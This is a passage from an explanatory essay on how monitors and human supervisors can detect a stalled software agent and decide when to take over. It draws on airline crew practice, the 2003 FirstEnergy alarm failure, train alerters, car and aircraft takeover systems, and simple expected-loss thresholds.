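Standard calls and expected replies work well for software because people can define them in advance. For the database agent, the standard profile could be one batch about every 30 seconds, no lock held for more than three minutes and no writes outside the address fields. If the progress count stops, the monitor calls the agent, then calls again if it gets no appropriate response within a minute. After two failed calls, the agent is considered suspect. If the agent has also written to a table that isn't part of its job, one failed call is enough. The second call adds less evidence if the same fault, such as a broken message queue, could have caused both failures.

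| What the monitoring pilot does | What a monitor could do for the database agent | What doesn't transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Calls out a deviation in standard words | Reports that no batch has finished for three minutes | The monitor detects only deviations that somebody defined |
| Expects a reply and then a correction | Requires the agent to name the batch, then commit or cancel it within a minute | A pilot may notice slurred or confused speech, while the monitor may check only the format |
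| Knows what should happen next | Compares the agent's actions with a list of steps and time limits | A pilot can tell when the usual steps no longer suit the situation |
| Takes the controls and lands | Passes the job to an engineer or a backup program | Most monitors can't do the agent's work themselves |

The hard part of the two-communication rule is judging what counts as responding "appropriately". A pilot knows enough about flying to see that a turn away from a thunderstorm is sensible but the same turn in clear sky is strange. A simple monitor lacks this knowledge. It can instead check the database for the right change, as with the progress table, but only where someone can specify that change beforehand.

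A second language model could judge less predictable replies, but if it came from the same provider as the agent's model, one failure could disable both. Airlines usually have the two pilots eat different meals for the same reason.

A company can't assume that adding a monitor will cut its risk by a factor of 1,000, because that number depends on a trained person who can both recognise the failure and finish the flight. But the company can copy the British airline's method by making a test copy of the agent hang at the worst moments, such as just after it has taken a lock. Engineers might anticipate these drills, but the monitoring program has no means of doing so. Even 800 drills without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the monitor and its backup fail in fewer than about one in 270 hangs of the kinds tested.

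## Why do human supervisors miss a machine that has silently stopped?

A monitoring pilot expects the other pilot to answer, but people who supervise machines more often wait for the machine to report trouble. A machine that has stopped reporting therefore looks the same to them as one with nothing to report. On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, went almost an hour and a half without realizing that a machine they relied on had stopped reporting, shortly before a blackout spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario.

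### The alarm failure of 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy's operators watched the grid through an energy management system, which collected measurements from power plants and substations and let the operators switch equipment remotely. Nobody can watch all those values at once, so alarm software flagged important changes with sounds and on-screen signals. The last valid alarm came in at 14:14, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. Soon afterwards, the alarm software stalled while processing an event, and no more alarms appeared. New data piled up until the software's buffers overflowed. FirstEnergy's system had no alarm to warn operators that the alarm software had failed, although such systems can include one.

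The alarm software that failed did not control the grid, but people relied on it to know when to act. Most of the energy management system kept collecting accurate measurements and passing them to neighbouring companies, and the operators could still open and close circuits. The automatic adjustment of power plants' output also stopped twice, for about 15 minutes each time, when both main servers were down, but this does not appear to have affected the blackout.

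| Time | On the grid and outside the control room | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Voltages are falling, but no FirstEnergy line has yet touched a tree | The last valid alarm arrives |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line disconnects and reconnects | No alarm |
| 14:32 | AEP, the neighbouring company that owns the other end of the line, calls about it | The operators say they have seen nothing |
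| 14:41–14:54 | The main server fails, then its backup; automatic pages go to the computer staff | Screens may have begun to update very slowly |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line fails | No alarm |
| 15:08 | The computer staff restart the main server | The alarm software is still frozen |
| 15:19 | AEP calls again, with confirmation from the site | An operator replies that there have been no alarms, so he sees no problem |
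| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line fails | No alarm |
| 15:35–15:36 | Power plants and MISO, the regional reliability coordinator, report trouble | The operators begin to suspect a problem, but on somebody else's system |
| 15:42 | Star–South Canton has just failed for good | An operator tells the computer staff, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers" |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line fails and the cascade begins | |

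The operators therefore worked for 88 minutes without knowing they had no alarms. One operator's log has a 14:14 entry about lost alarms, but the investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or later. The report is also inconsistent about what happened at 15:42. In two passages, an operator tells the computer staff about the alarms, but in a third, the computer staff tell the operators.

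The system still held the evidence the operators needed, the true position of every circuit breaker it monitored, but without alarms they would have had to search for it screen by screen. They compared AEP's reports with the actual breaker positions only after the line had failed for good. Several paper charts on the wall had also stopped updating. The paper kept scrolling while the pens drew the last valid measurement as a flat line, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

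The computer staff knew that the servers had failed but not that the alarms had stopped. After the restart at 15:08, a diagnostic program confirmed that all the expected processes were running, so they considered the problem solved. The alarm software passed this liveness check even though it was frozen. Nobody asked the operators whether alarms were arriving again. When the staff and the operators finally talked about the alarms, they discussed restarting the whole system, which later turned out to be the only cure. They decided against it because the grid was already in a dangerous condition and the operators would have had even less information until the restart finished.

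MISO might have noticed what FirstEnergy missed, but one of its own tools, a program that estimated the state of the regional grid every five minutes, had also stopped. An analyst had switched off the program's automatic schedule to fix a fault. He or she got a correct result by hand shortly after 13:00, but forgot to switch the schedule back on before going to lunch. Nobody noticed until about 14:40.

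The stalled program did not cause the blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report of the organisation responsible for grid reliability in North America, explicitly rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames people's and companies' decisions and failures to act. Three important lines failed because FirstEnergy had let trees grow into them. But the stalled alarms took away the operators' chance to respond. Modelling by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force indicates that cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have prevented the later loss of the Sammis–Star line. Working alarms would have made that decision possible, though the operators had no training for this kind of emergency and might not have made it.

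### Why silence sounds like good news

An alarm system reports only exceptions, so an empty alarm list can mean that the grid is healthy or that the alarm system has stopped working. Silence is more suspicious when alarms are normally frequent. If a control room gets one alarm every ten minutes on average, at random times, the chance of getting none for 88 minutes is e^(−8.8), or about 1 in 6,600, and anybody who thought about it would suspect the alarm system. If alarms come every two hours on average, the chance is 48%, so the same silence is very weak evidence of a failure.

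People seldom make this calculation, because a missing alarm doesn't attract attention and somebody has to remember that one was due. At FirstEnergy, the operators also took the silence as evidence that their callers were wrong. That would have been reasonable if the alarms had been working, but AEP's call was itself a reason to doubt that they were. The mistake spread to AEP, where staff decided a minute after the second call to treat their own equipment's record of the event as a "fluke".

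The operators rarely shared such clues with each other. One worked across the hall from the others, each kept a separate handwritten log, and shift changes included no systematic briefing. Five odd phone calls listed on one page would have been much harder to explain away than a single call.

### Long watches and reliable machines

Attention also declines when people watch for something that rarely happens, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It is worst when supervisors have nothing to do but watch, as is the case when an agent is working well.

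When an agent rarely fails, checking it feels pointless. Suppose a supervisor checks an agent 20 times a day and the agent hangs twice a year. Only one check in 3,650 can be the first to find a hang, and the rest confirm that everything is fine. A sensible person with other work will check less often, and will usually be right to. But the less often they check, the longer a hang goes unnoticed.

Researchers call the result automation-induced complacency. It typically appears when people must divide their attention among several tasks and leave one to automation that isn't perfectly reliable. According to earlier research reviewed in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), inexperience, a high workload and a long record of good performance all encourage it.

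Two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory tested whether a better explanation from the automation would help. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while also watching camera pictures for threats and answering a commander's questions. A program suggested route changes, and participants had to accept or reject each one. The suggestions were right 66% of the time. One group saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw the reason for it. A third group saw the reason and when the program had received the information behind it, so they could tell how old the information was.

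In the first experiment, 60 people completed the task without any information of their own about the alternative route. Seeing the reason reduced complacency. Adding the time of the information undid some of this benefit because it created ambiguity. Participants performed worse, and their trust matched the program's reliability less well. In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and seeing the reason made little difference. Adding the time again appeared to encourage complacency, as participants performed worse and decided faster.

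This result weakens the case for displaying the age of data, but it doesn't show that people are better off not knowing it. Supervisors who see only a time must still work out whether the information is too old to use, while two other tasks compete for their attention. The experiments also tested a program that kept giving advice, some of it bad. A program that is wrong a third of the time is far less reliable than the machines that make people complacent in practice. Fast decisions are only indirect evidence of complacency, since people may decide quickly for good reasons. Vigilance was also a problem in the first experiment, where three of the 16 people whom the researchers excused or dismissed had fallen asleep.

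Even a supervisor who notices the stop may no longer know enough to take over, because supervisors stop following the details of work that automation does for them. Wright and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which an intermediate level of automation kept people better aware of what was happening but did not improve their understanding of what it meant. FirstEnergy's operators had a similar problem after 15:42. They knew by then that their computers were faulty, but they had only 24 minutes before the cascade to reconstruct more than an hour of events from phone calls. At 15:56, when told of a severe overload on their own Sammis–Star line, they still believed the trouble lay elsewhere: "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

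### Silent failures in automated cars

Driving simulators allow a fairer comparison than accidents do, because researchers can make the automation fail with or without a warning. A car can alert its driver to take over when it detects that it is reaching a limit. In a silent failure it gives no warning, for instance because it has misclassified an object ahead or has a fault it can't detect, so the driver has to notice the failure from the car's behaviour or the road.

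Drivers in simulators are slower to take control after a silent failure than after an alert. They also manoeuvre more sharply and come closer to a collision. The second or two that an alert saves therefore also makes the takeover safer, because a driver who starts sooner can manoeuvre more gently.

What the driver was doing before the failure also matters. In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns after silent automation failures*, Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) studied drivers with and without a non-driving-related task (NDRT) when the automation in a simulator failed without warning. The task changed both how drivers responded and where they looked. This fits the convoy research, where complacency is mainly a problem of divided attention. The condition is also realistic, since the main attraction of an automated car is being free to do something else.

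Whether supervisors notice a problem may depend more on how visible it is than on how serious it is. In two simulator experiments, with 24 and 27 people, drivers needed to intervene about every three minutes. They responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car ahead, but in some situations they often failed to react when the automation itself failed. These drivers had far more reason to stay alert than someone on a motorway, who may go months without needing to intervene.

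A failure makes people more watchful for a while. *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*, from the German vehicle-inspection company DEKRA, describes an experiment that measured how much of a ten-minute period drivers spent looking at the road and the controls. The share was 35% at first, about 44% after the car asked them to take over for no reason, and 54% after a silent error. If each driver experienced the two failures in that order, some of the second increase may be due to the first failure. The drivers' ratings of their own trust showed a less clear pattern, so asking supervisors whether they still trust a machine is a poor way to find out how closely they watch it.

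Ten minutes is too short to show how long the effect lasts. Even at the highest figure, the driver is looking elsewhere almost half the time.

### A synthetic pilot that fails its team

In the driving studies, one person supervises one machine. Researchers at Arizona State University instead studied teams of three that flew a simulated drone and photographed targets on the ground. A trained experimenter in another room played the pilot, following a script so that every team faced the same faults. Two volunteers acted as navigator and photographer, and they believed the pilot was a computer program. All three communicated by text chat.

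In one of the experiments, 22 teams flew ten missions of 40 minutes each. From the second mission on, each included a display fault, which hid information from one member of the team, and a fault in the pilot. There were three pilot faults:

- The pilot asked the same question again and again, although a teammate had already sent the answer.
- The pilot flew on to the next target before the photographer had taken the picture.
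- The pilot misunderstood its instructions and, for example, kept adjusting the altitude for the wrong target.

In all of these cases, the pilot stayed active rather than going silent. Like a looping agent, it sent messages that each made sense on their own. The two people had to notice from the chat and the aircraft's movements that the pilot had lost track of the situation. They then had limited time to correct it, usually by resending the target information or directing the pilot back to the target it had missed.

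The researchers sorted the teams into stronger and weaker groups. In an analysis of 19 teams, the strongest overcame an average of 1.8 faults per mission and the weakest about 1.1, but this gap is expected because the number of faults overcome was one of the sorting criteria. The total number of messages did not differ between the groups, but their content did. In normal flight, members of the strongest teams volunteered information, such as their status or a suggested next step, 1.2 times a minute. This rose to 1.6 during display faults and 2.0 during pilot faults. The corresponding rates for the weakest teams were 0.9, 1.4 and 1.5, so they hardly distinguished between a broken display and a broken teammate.

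The strongest teams also asked about twice as many questions per minute when the pilot failed as in normal flight. The researchers had expected good teams to ask fewer questions and volunteer more information. The result makes sense for a supervisor, because a question is also a simple way to check for a response.

As teams gained practice over the missions, they overcame more of the display faults but fewer of the pilot faults. Some pilot faults were harder than others, so the order in which they came may explain part of the decline. Still, the result suggests that people may not learn to recognise a failing partner just by working with it.

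*The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2018) compares one strong team with one weak team. The strong team communicated more effectively during display faults, pilot faults and a simulated cyberattack, and appeared more flexible. A comparison of only two teams can illustrate this pattern but not test it. In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues used two experiments to correlate measures of how teams adapted to sudden changes with how well they performed. Such correlations can't show that teaching a weak team to communicate like a strong one would improve its results, because skilled people may simply be better at both adapting and performing.

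### Old data that looks new

Airliners depend on displays that distinguish current data from old. On the Boeing 787, a monitoring function checks the age of messages sent over the network between the aircraft's systems. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), this function could be lost after the aircraft had been powered continuously for 51 days, and the loss could go undetected. The FAA, the American regulator, ordered airlines that year to switch the aircraft's electrical power off and on at regular intervals.

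A press article republished by the International Federation of Airworthiness lists the possible consequences given in the directive. The displays might show misleading airspeed, attitude, altitude and engine readings, and the horns that warn of a stall or excessive speed might stop working. According to the FAA's summary, the danger arises when the lost age check coincides with the failure of a network switch, though the article makes it sound as if 51 days of power were enough. The age check is a safeguard, so losing it does no harm until there is old data for it to detect.

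The order prevents a known fault by restarting the system before the fault can appear. If the age check failed for some other reason, restarting on schedule would not reveal it. A safer general design shows a value only while the age check keeps confirming the value's age. If the check stops working, the values disappear and the crew can see that something is wrong. AUTOSAR's expiring permission for watchdog resets follows the same principle. But a fault in the age check can also remove good data, and a pilot may prefer a slightly old altitude to none, so crossing out a value or changing its colour may be better than removing it.

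A display should calculate a value's age from when the sensor took the measurement, not from when the screen last updated. Otherwise, a frozen number will always appear new if the screen regularly redraws it. The age at which a value counts as old also has to depend on how often its source reports. Grid equipment reports at intervals from a few seconds to several minutes. If the rule is three missed reports, a value due every four seconds becomes old after 12 seconds, and one due every five minutes after 15 minutes. A circuit breaker may stay closed for months, so the display has to use the time its state was last confirmed rather than the time it last changed.

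The convoy experiments suggest that showing the time alone may not help, so the display should also mark the value as old once it passes the limit. The supervisor would then not have to judge whether the value is too old, which seems to have caused trouble in the experiments, but they did not include such a mark.

### Alarms for missing signals

Marking old data works only if somebody is looking at the screen, so a missing signal should also set off an alarm. Because real alarms come irregularly, the system needs scheduled test alarms. For example, a test event could enter FirstEnergy's alarm software every five minutes by the same route as real measurements, and a separate timer would ring if the resulting alarm was more than a minute late. If the software had stalled at 14:15, the timer would have rung by 14:21, six minutes before the first disturbance on the Star–South Canton line and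 81 minutes before the operators realized the software had failed.

The timer would have to run on other equipment, because both of FirstEnergy's main servers failed within the next 40 minutes. It would also have to ring in the control room, because the automatic messages about the failed servers that afternoon reached only the computer staff. After a repair, the same test event would show whether alarms were arriving again, which the diagnostic program at 15:08 could not show.

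The 2003 failure strongly supports this measure, but it is one case seen in hindsight. The driving-simulator experiments support a closely related point, that people respond sooner to an announced failure than to a silent one. They don't test whether operators would keep responding to a timer that often rang for no good reason.

### Rules and practice for supervisors

Just as airline crews count unanswered calls, a control room could count outside reports that contradict its display and require someone to test the display after the second. At FirstEnergy, AEP's second call would have triggered that test at 15:19, 23 minutes before the operators recognised the problem and 13 minutes before the Hanna–Juniper line failed. A shared log would make this rule workable, because the two reports may reach different people.

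Supervisors also need to practise taking over. FirstEnergy relied on job experience and gave its operators no simulator training for emergencies, although they had never been through a major disturbance. The British airline's simulator checks are the best evidence that practice helps, but those pilots already knew how to fly the aircraft themselves. The Arizona State results suggest that supervisors should practise with a partner that fails while still sending messages, as well as with screens that go blank. It is uncertain how often they need to repeat the exercise.

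For the database agent, the dashboard could replace the word "running" with the time since the last committed batch, shown in red once it reaches the three-minute limit. It should also list the agent's open transaction, access token and paused backup, which an administrator who has spent the day on other work would otherwise have to discover one by one. Drills with a hung test copy should be unannounced. They should measure how long the monitor and the administrator each take to notice the hang, and how long the administrator then takes to close the transaction, withdraw the token and restart the backup.

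## When is the evidence strong enough to take over?

A monitor can mistakenly take control from an agent that is still working, or leave control with one that has stopped. The takeover threshold, meaning the amount of evidence at which the monitor takes control, should depend on how much harm each mistake would do.

Let p be the probability that the agent is unresponsive, F the loss from displacing a working agent, and W the loss from leaving an unresponsive one in control. Taking over is a mistake only if the agent was working, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. Holding back is a mistake only if the agent had stopped, so its expected loss is p × W. Taking over is better when p × W is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

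p > F / (F + W)

Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so they can be measured in money, hours or any other unit. With F = 1 and W = 9, the threshold is 10%. The monitor should then sometimes take over from an agent that is probably fine, and takeovers at exactly 10% would be wrong nine times out of ten. People find this uncomfortable and tend to want near-certainty first, but waiting for 99% makes sense only if a needless takeover is 99 times worse than a missed failure, which people seldom believe.

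Designers can also lower the threshold by making needless takeovers less harmful. Suppose undoing all 4,000 of the database agent's corrections would do as much harm as leaving it hung, so F and W are both 9 and the threshold is 50%. If the agent commits its corrections in 40 batches, a takeover undoes at most one batch, which lowers F to about 0.2 and the threshold to about 2.4%.

### What a missed challenge shows

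A challenge is any question or test that a working agent should answer in time. To estimate the probability that an agent that missed a challenge is unresponsive, the monitor needs the share of all agents that are unresponsive and the rates at which working and unresponsive agents miss challenges. The figures here are illustrative. One agent in 1,000 is unresponsive when the monitor checks. A working agent misses 5% of challenges, perhaps because it is busy, and an unresponsive one misses 99%.

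Of 100,000 checks, 100 would then be on unresponsive agents and 99,900 on working ones. The table shows how many of each would produce various kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Unresponsive agents | Working agents | Probability that the agent is unresponsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| One missed challenge | 99 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Two missed challenges, independent of each other | 98 | 250 | 28% |
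| Two missed challenges, if a working agent that missed one misses the next half the time | 98 | 2,498 | 4% |
| One missed challenge and a deviation that half of unresponsive agents show but only 1% of working ones | 50 | 50 | 50% |

One missed challenge is weak evidence because working agents are much more common than unresponsive ones. With a 10% threshold, the monitor should act after two independent misses, or after one miss combined with a deviation that is 50 times more likely in an unresponsive agent. The airlines' two-communication rule has the same structure, though nobody seems to have derived it this way.

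Designers are most likely to overlook the fourth row. A working agent that missed the first challenge because its message queue was blocked will probably miss the second for the same reason. If such an agent has a 50% chance of missing each further challenge, the monitor needs four misses in a row to pass 10%. It would do better to send the second challenge through another channel, so that a blocked queue can't cause both misses. For the database agent, the first challenge could be a test job in its job list and the second a question over its chat connection.

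The result also depends heavily on the starting probability, p. If the monitor sends a challenge only after the progress count has stopped for three minutes, perhaps one agent in 20 is unresponsive at that point, and a single miss raises the probability to 51%. A company can estimate p from its records of past stalls. The suspicion level from a phi accrual detector can't replace p, because it doesn't account for how rare failures are.

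### How much time there is to ask

The monitor's deadline for deciding whether to take over is the last safe moment to act minus the time it takes to transfer control. Suppose the backup that the database agent paused must be running again by 2:00, and the administrator needs 20 minutes to end the agent's session and restart the backup. The monitor then has to decide by 1:40. If each challenge takes a minute, it has time for four if it notices the stall at 1:36, but only one if it notices at 1:39. Preparing the commands in advance could cut the transfer to five minutes, which would leave time for 15 more challenges.

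Before the deadline, asking again is often better than taking over, even if p is already above the threshold. Suppose two misses have raised p to 28%, and each extra minute of a hang adds a loss of only 0.1. Taking over now has an expected loss of 0.72, because there's a 72% chance of displacing a working agent. Asking once more through another independent channel has an expected loss of about 0.07, with about 0.03 from the possible delay and 0.04 from the chance that a working agent misses again and loses control anyway. At the last safe moment, however, the loss from a delay is the full 9 if the agent has stopped, so the expected loss from waiting is 2.5 and the monitor should take over. The formula's threshold therefore applies when there is no time left to ask again.

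Trujillo and Gregory name much the same considerations for aircraft. In their view, the right moment for automation to take control depends on how critical the pilot's actions are to safety, how sensitively the system detects a change, and how the takeover affects the whole system.

### Trains: a button that a drowsy driver can press

Railways have used automatic takeovers for decades. An American locomotive has an alerter, which sounds an alarm if the engineer (the driver) hasn't moved a control or pressed a reset button for a set time. If the engineer still doesn't respond, the alerter cuts the power and applies the brakes.

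The federal rule for freight locomotives, which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025, sets the alerter's interval in seconds at 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, give or take ten seconds. That is 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph. The train covers two-thirds of a mile in both cases, so the rule in effect limits how far it may travel without a response from the engineer. Below 20 mph the interval is about two minutes. The railroad must also test the alerter before a train leaves its first terminal, by letting the time run out until the brakes come on. For passenger trains, another rule on FindLaw requires the railroad to choose the timing with its top speed and signal system in mind, and to document its reasons.

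The German device, SIFA, requires the driver to hold a control down and release it briefly at least every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't release it, a lamp lights at 30 seconds, a horn sounds at 32.5, and the train stops automatically at 35 (Peter et al.). Letting go for more than five seconds also triggers the emergency brake. The device can therefore detect a driver who slumps onto the control as well as one who falls away from it.

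Neither device requires much thought, and people can learn to respond by habit. Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues (1977), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device*, found that drivers spontaneously developed a rhythm for working such a device, which let them operate it correctly even when their vigilance was low. A correct response is therefore much weaker evidence that the driver is alert. In the illustrative figures above, an unresponsive agent answers 1% of challenges, so an answer makes the odds of failure 95 times smaller. If a drowsy driver answers half the time, an answer only roughly halves the odds.

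Sometimes the response doesn't come from the driver. On 17 August 2014, a freight train passed a stop signal at Hoxie, Arkansas, and hit another head-on. *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains*, by the American accident investigator NTSB, reports that the engineer and conductor of the first train died and the two crew members of the other were seriously injured. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *Fatigue and sleep apnea played a role in fatal train collision* reports that the NTSB concluded both men on the first train were probably asleep.

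That train's engineer had switched on a horn sequencer, which sounds the long and short blasts required at road crossings, and left it running for just over four minutes. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015) explains that on 40 locomotives of this type, each automatic blast reset the alerter. Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Meeting on 2014 Freight Trains' Collision* (2016) quotes the NTSB's acting chairman as saying that alerters had treated automated events "as if they had been human inputs". The database agent's background heartbeat has the same fault.

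Without these resets, the alerter could have sounded twice while the sequencer was running. The engineer then switched the sequencer off 44 seconds before the collision. At 45 mph the alerter's interval was 53 seconds, so it could not have sounded in the time that remained. The alerter's role is in some doubt because the lead locomotive's recorder was destroyed and the engineer may have been pressing the reset button himself. The Federal Railroad Administration couldn't tell whether an alarm would have prevented the crash. But tests on another locomotive in the series clearly showed the design fault. Union Pacific has corrected it, and the current rule counts only the engineer's own movement of the horn handle.

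Cameras might detect a drowsy engineer whom the button misses. In *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2026) tested two monitoring systems with nine engineers in a locomotive simulator. A fixed camera often lost sight of the engineers' faces because they shifted in their seats or stood up, particularly as they grew tired. Five engineers also wore eye-tracking glasses, which lost track of one engineer's pupils completely for five minutes. The researchers concluded that neither system, in its current form, could reliably assess engineers minute by minute.

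Treating repeated misses as independent can be misleading. During those five minutes, a monitor that checked the glasses every ten seconds would have recorded 30 misses in a row, all from one tracking fault. The camera's problem is in some ways worse, because it lost data most often when the engineers were becoming tired, which is when the data mattered most.

### Cars: a driver who must prove to be available

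UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane and speed without the driver's help, at up to 130 km/h, on roads with no pedestrians and a barrier between opposing traffic. The driver must be able to take over when asked. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record.

The 2023 version of the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring the car to treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as blinking, a head movement or an input to the controls, have each confirmed availability in the last 30 seconds. When confirmation lapses, the car warns the driver at once. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand, a request that the driver take over, and make it more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still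 doesn't respond, the car starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre at least ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

A driver could lose consciousness just after the car last confirmed that he or she was available. If the manufacturer uses the full 30 and 15 seconds and starts the manoeuvre as soon as the rule allows, the car begins to stop 55 seconds later. At 130 km/h it has then travelled almost 2 kilometres, and it needs another nine seconds and about 160 metres to stop. This is nearly twice the distance that an American freight train may cover before its alarm, but the car's delay is less dangerous than the comparison suggests, because the car is still steering and braking for itself during those 55 seconds. An unconscious driver therefore does little harm unless something happens that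 the car can't handle.

That is why the regulation treats failures of the car differently. After a severe failure of the vehicle or its automated driving, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* summarises a later amendment, which mainly concerns lane changes and terminology and doesn't appear to alter these times.

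Ten seconds is less clearly enough for a driver who does respond. IOTA's *DfT concern over 10 second rule for all lane keeping systems* reports on a study published by Britain's Department for Transport. Drivers who had been using a mobile phone took back control faster than others, but they often kept using the phone and may not have fully understood what they needed to do on the road. A fast response shows that the driver noticed the demand, but the car also needs evidence that the driver can drive. Similarly, a monitor that returns control to an agent after one quick reply may be giving it to an agent that cannot do the task.

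Some cars designed to be driven with hands on the wheel use a simpler rule. According to *Determination of unresponsive driver*, a section of a Kia owner's manual, the car classifies the driver as unresponsive if a hands-off warning continues and nobody grasps the wheel. It then makes an emergency stop.

### Aircraft: acting at the last moment, or early

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on fighter jets doesn't need to determine whether a pilot has lost consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or focused so closely on a target that they haven't noticed the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and calculates the pull-up that would avoid a crash. When it is almost too late for that pull-up to work, the system performs it and then returns control to the pilot.

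If an aircraft is six seconds from a crash and the pull-up takes four and a half, an automatic system has a second and a half to decide whether to take over, which is too short to ask the pilot a question and get an answer. But waiting until then provides evidence about whether the pilot is responsive. Many healthy pilots fly towards the ground on purpose, and ten seconds before impact most of them still intend to pull up, but hardly any would leave it until the last possible moment. Waiting also means that a needless takeover does little harm, because by then a healthy pilot would have to pull up anyway.

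Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves, involving 13 pilots. This is the manufacturer's count, and it doesn't measure how often the system intervenes when it shouldn't, which matters for acceptance as well as safety. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, notes that pilots are adamant about having the final authority, and they would probably soon switch off a system that often interrupted deliberate low flying. Auto GCAS also protects against only one result of incapacitation, which is flying into the ground. If a pilot lost consciousness in level flight at high altitude, the system would not activate until the aircraft came close to the ground.

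Garmin Autoland, a system for smaller aircraft, can't wait that long because it has to choose an airport, fly there, tell air traffic control what it is doing and land. Garmin confirmed in a statement, quoted in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*, that the system was first used outside tests and demonstrations on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers left Aspen, Colorado, and landed itself near Denver.

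Early reports gave the wrong impression of why Autoland took control of the King Air. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* reported that the pilot had become incapacitated. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that both pilots had stayed conscious and capable throughout, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025). The cabin had suddenly lost pressure, and heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* adds that the pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged. The Federal Aviation Administration said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). That silence may have made incapacitation seem more likely to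 people on the ground.

The operator has an interest in how its pilots appear, but the aircraft's next flight supports its account of the pressure loss. Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, reports that the aircraft left for Oklahoma City the next day, flying at 11,000 feet. That is low for an aircraft of this type and close to the highest altitude at which a crew can manage without cabin pressure.

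The flight is good evidence that Autoland can complete a takeover in a real emergency, but not that it can detect an incapacitated pilot, because according to the operator no pilot was incapacitated. The activation wasn't clearly a false alarm either. Lack of oxygen impairs judgement, often without the person noticing, so a loss of cabin pressure makes incapacitation far more likely than the usual one case in many thousands of flights. If the probability is already a few per cent and the crew can switch the system off, there is a strong case for starting the landing before anyone has failed to answer a question.

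The systems differ largely because their false alarms have different costs.

| System | What triggers the takeover | What it does | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| American alerter | No response after about two-thirds of a mile and an alarm | Cuts power and brakes | A stopped train and delays behind it |
| SIFA | A control held for 35 seconds or released for more than five | Stops the train | The same |
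| Car under Regulation 157 | No response to a transition demand for at least ten seconds | Brakes to a standstill | A car stopped on a motorway |
| Auto GCAS | A pull-up that is about to become too late | Pulls up and returns control | An interrupted manoeuvre |
| Garmin Autoland | In the 2025 case, apparently, lost cabin pressure | Flies to an airport and lands | A diversion, unless the pilots switch it off |

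### Staged responses

A monitor can restrict the agent as an intermediate step between asking a question and removing control. The database could let the database agent finish its current batch but refuse it any new one. This would delay a working agent by a few minutes and prevent a hung agent from starting new changes if it resumed. The agent would still hold its lock and the backup would stay paused, so the restriction would prevent only part of the loss.

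Restricting an agent and removing its control have separate thresholds. The earlier figures were F = 1 and W = 9. If restricting a working agent causes 0.05 units of harm, and restricting an unresponsive one prevents 4 of the 9, the threshold for restriction is 0.05 / (0.05 + 4), or about 1.2%. Removing control then causes a further 0.95 units of harm if the agent is working and prevents the remaining 5 if it isn't, so the threshold for removal is 0.95 / (0.95 + 5), or 16%. This is higher than the original 10% because the restriction has already prevented some of the harm.

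With the illustrative challenge figures, one missed challenge (2%) justifies restricting the agent, and a second miss through an independent channel (28%) justifies removing its control. A second miss through the same channel (4%) isn't enough to remove control, so the agent stays restricted while the monitor tries another way of reaching it. One miss together with a serious deviation (50%) justifies removing control immediately.

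The restriction must not block the response test described earlier, in which the agent writes to a reserved row. If the database rejected all the agent's new transactions, even a healthy agent would fail every later test, so the database should keep accepting writes to that row. The database also has to enforce the restriction itself, since a hung agent can't follow an instruction to limit its own transactions.

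The stages on a train or in a car are also meant to wake the person. The SIFA lamp and horn may rouse a drowsy driver, and so may the brief jolt of braking that Regulation 157 allows as a warning. A hung program doesn't respond better to a louder alarm, so for software each stage should add a new kind of evidence or a new limit on harm. If there isn't time for every stage, the monitor should skip the ones that no longer fit.

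### When stopping is itself dangerous

The formula has assumed that taking control from an unresponsive agent prevents the whole loss W. Often it doesn't, because the takeover does damage of its own. If R is the loss that remains after taking over from an unresponsive agent, the takeover prevents only W − R, and the threshold becomes:

p > F / (F + W − R)

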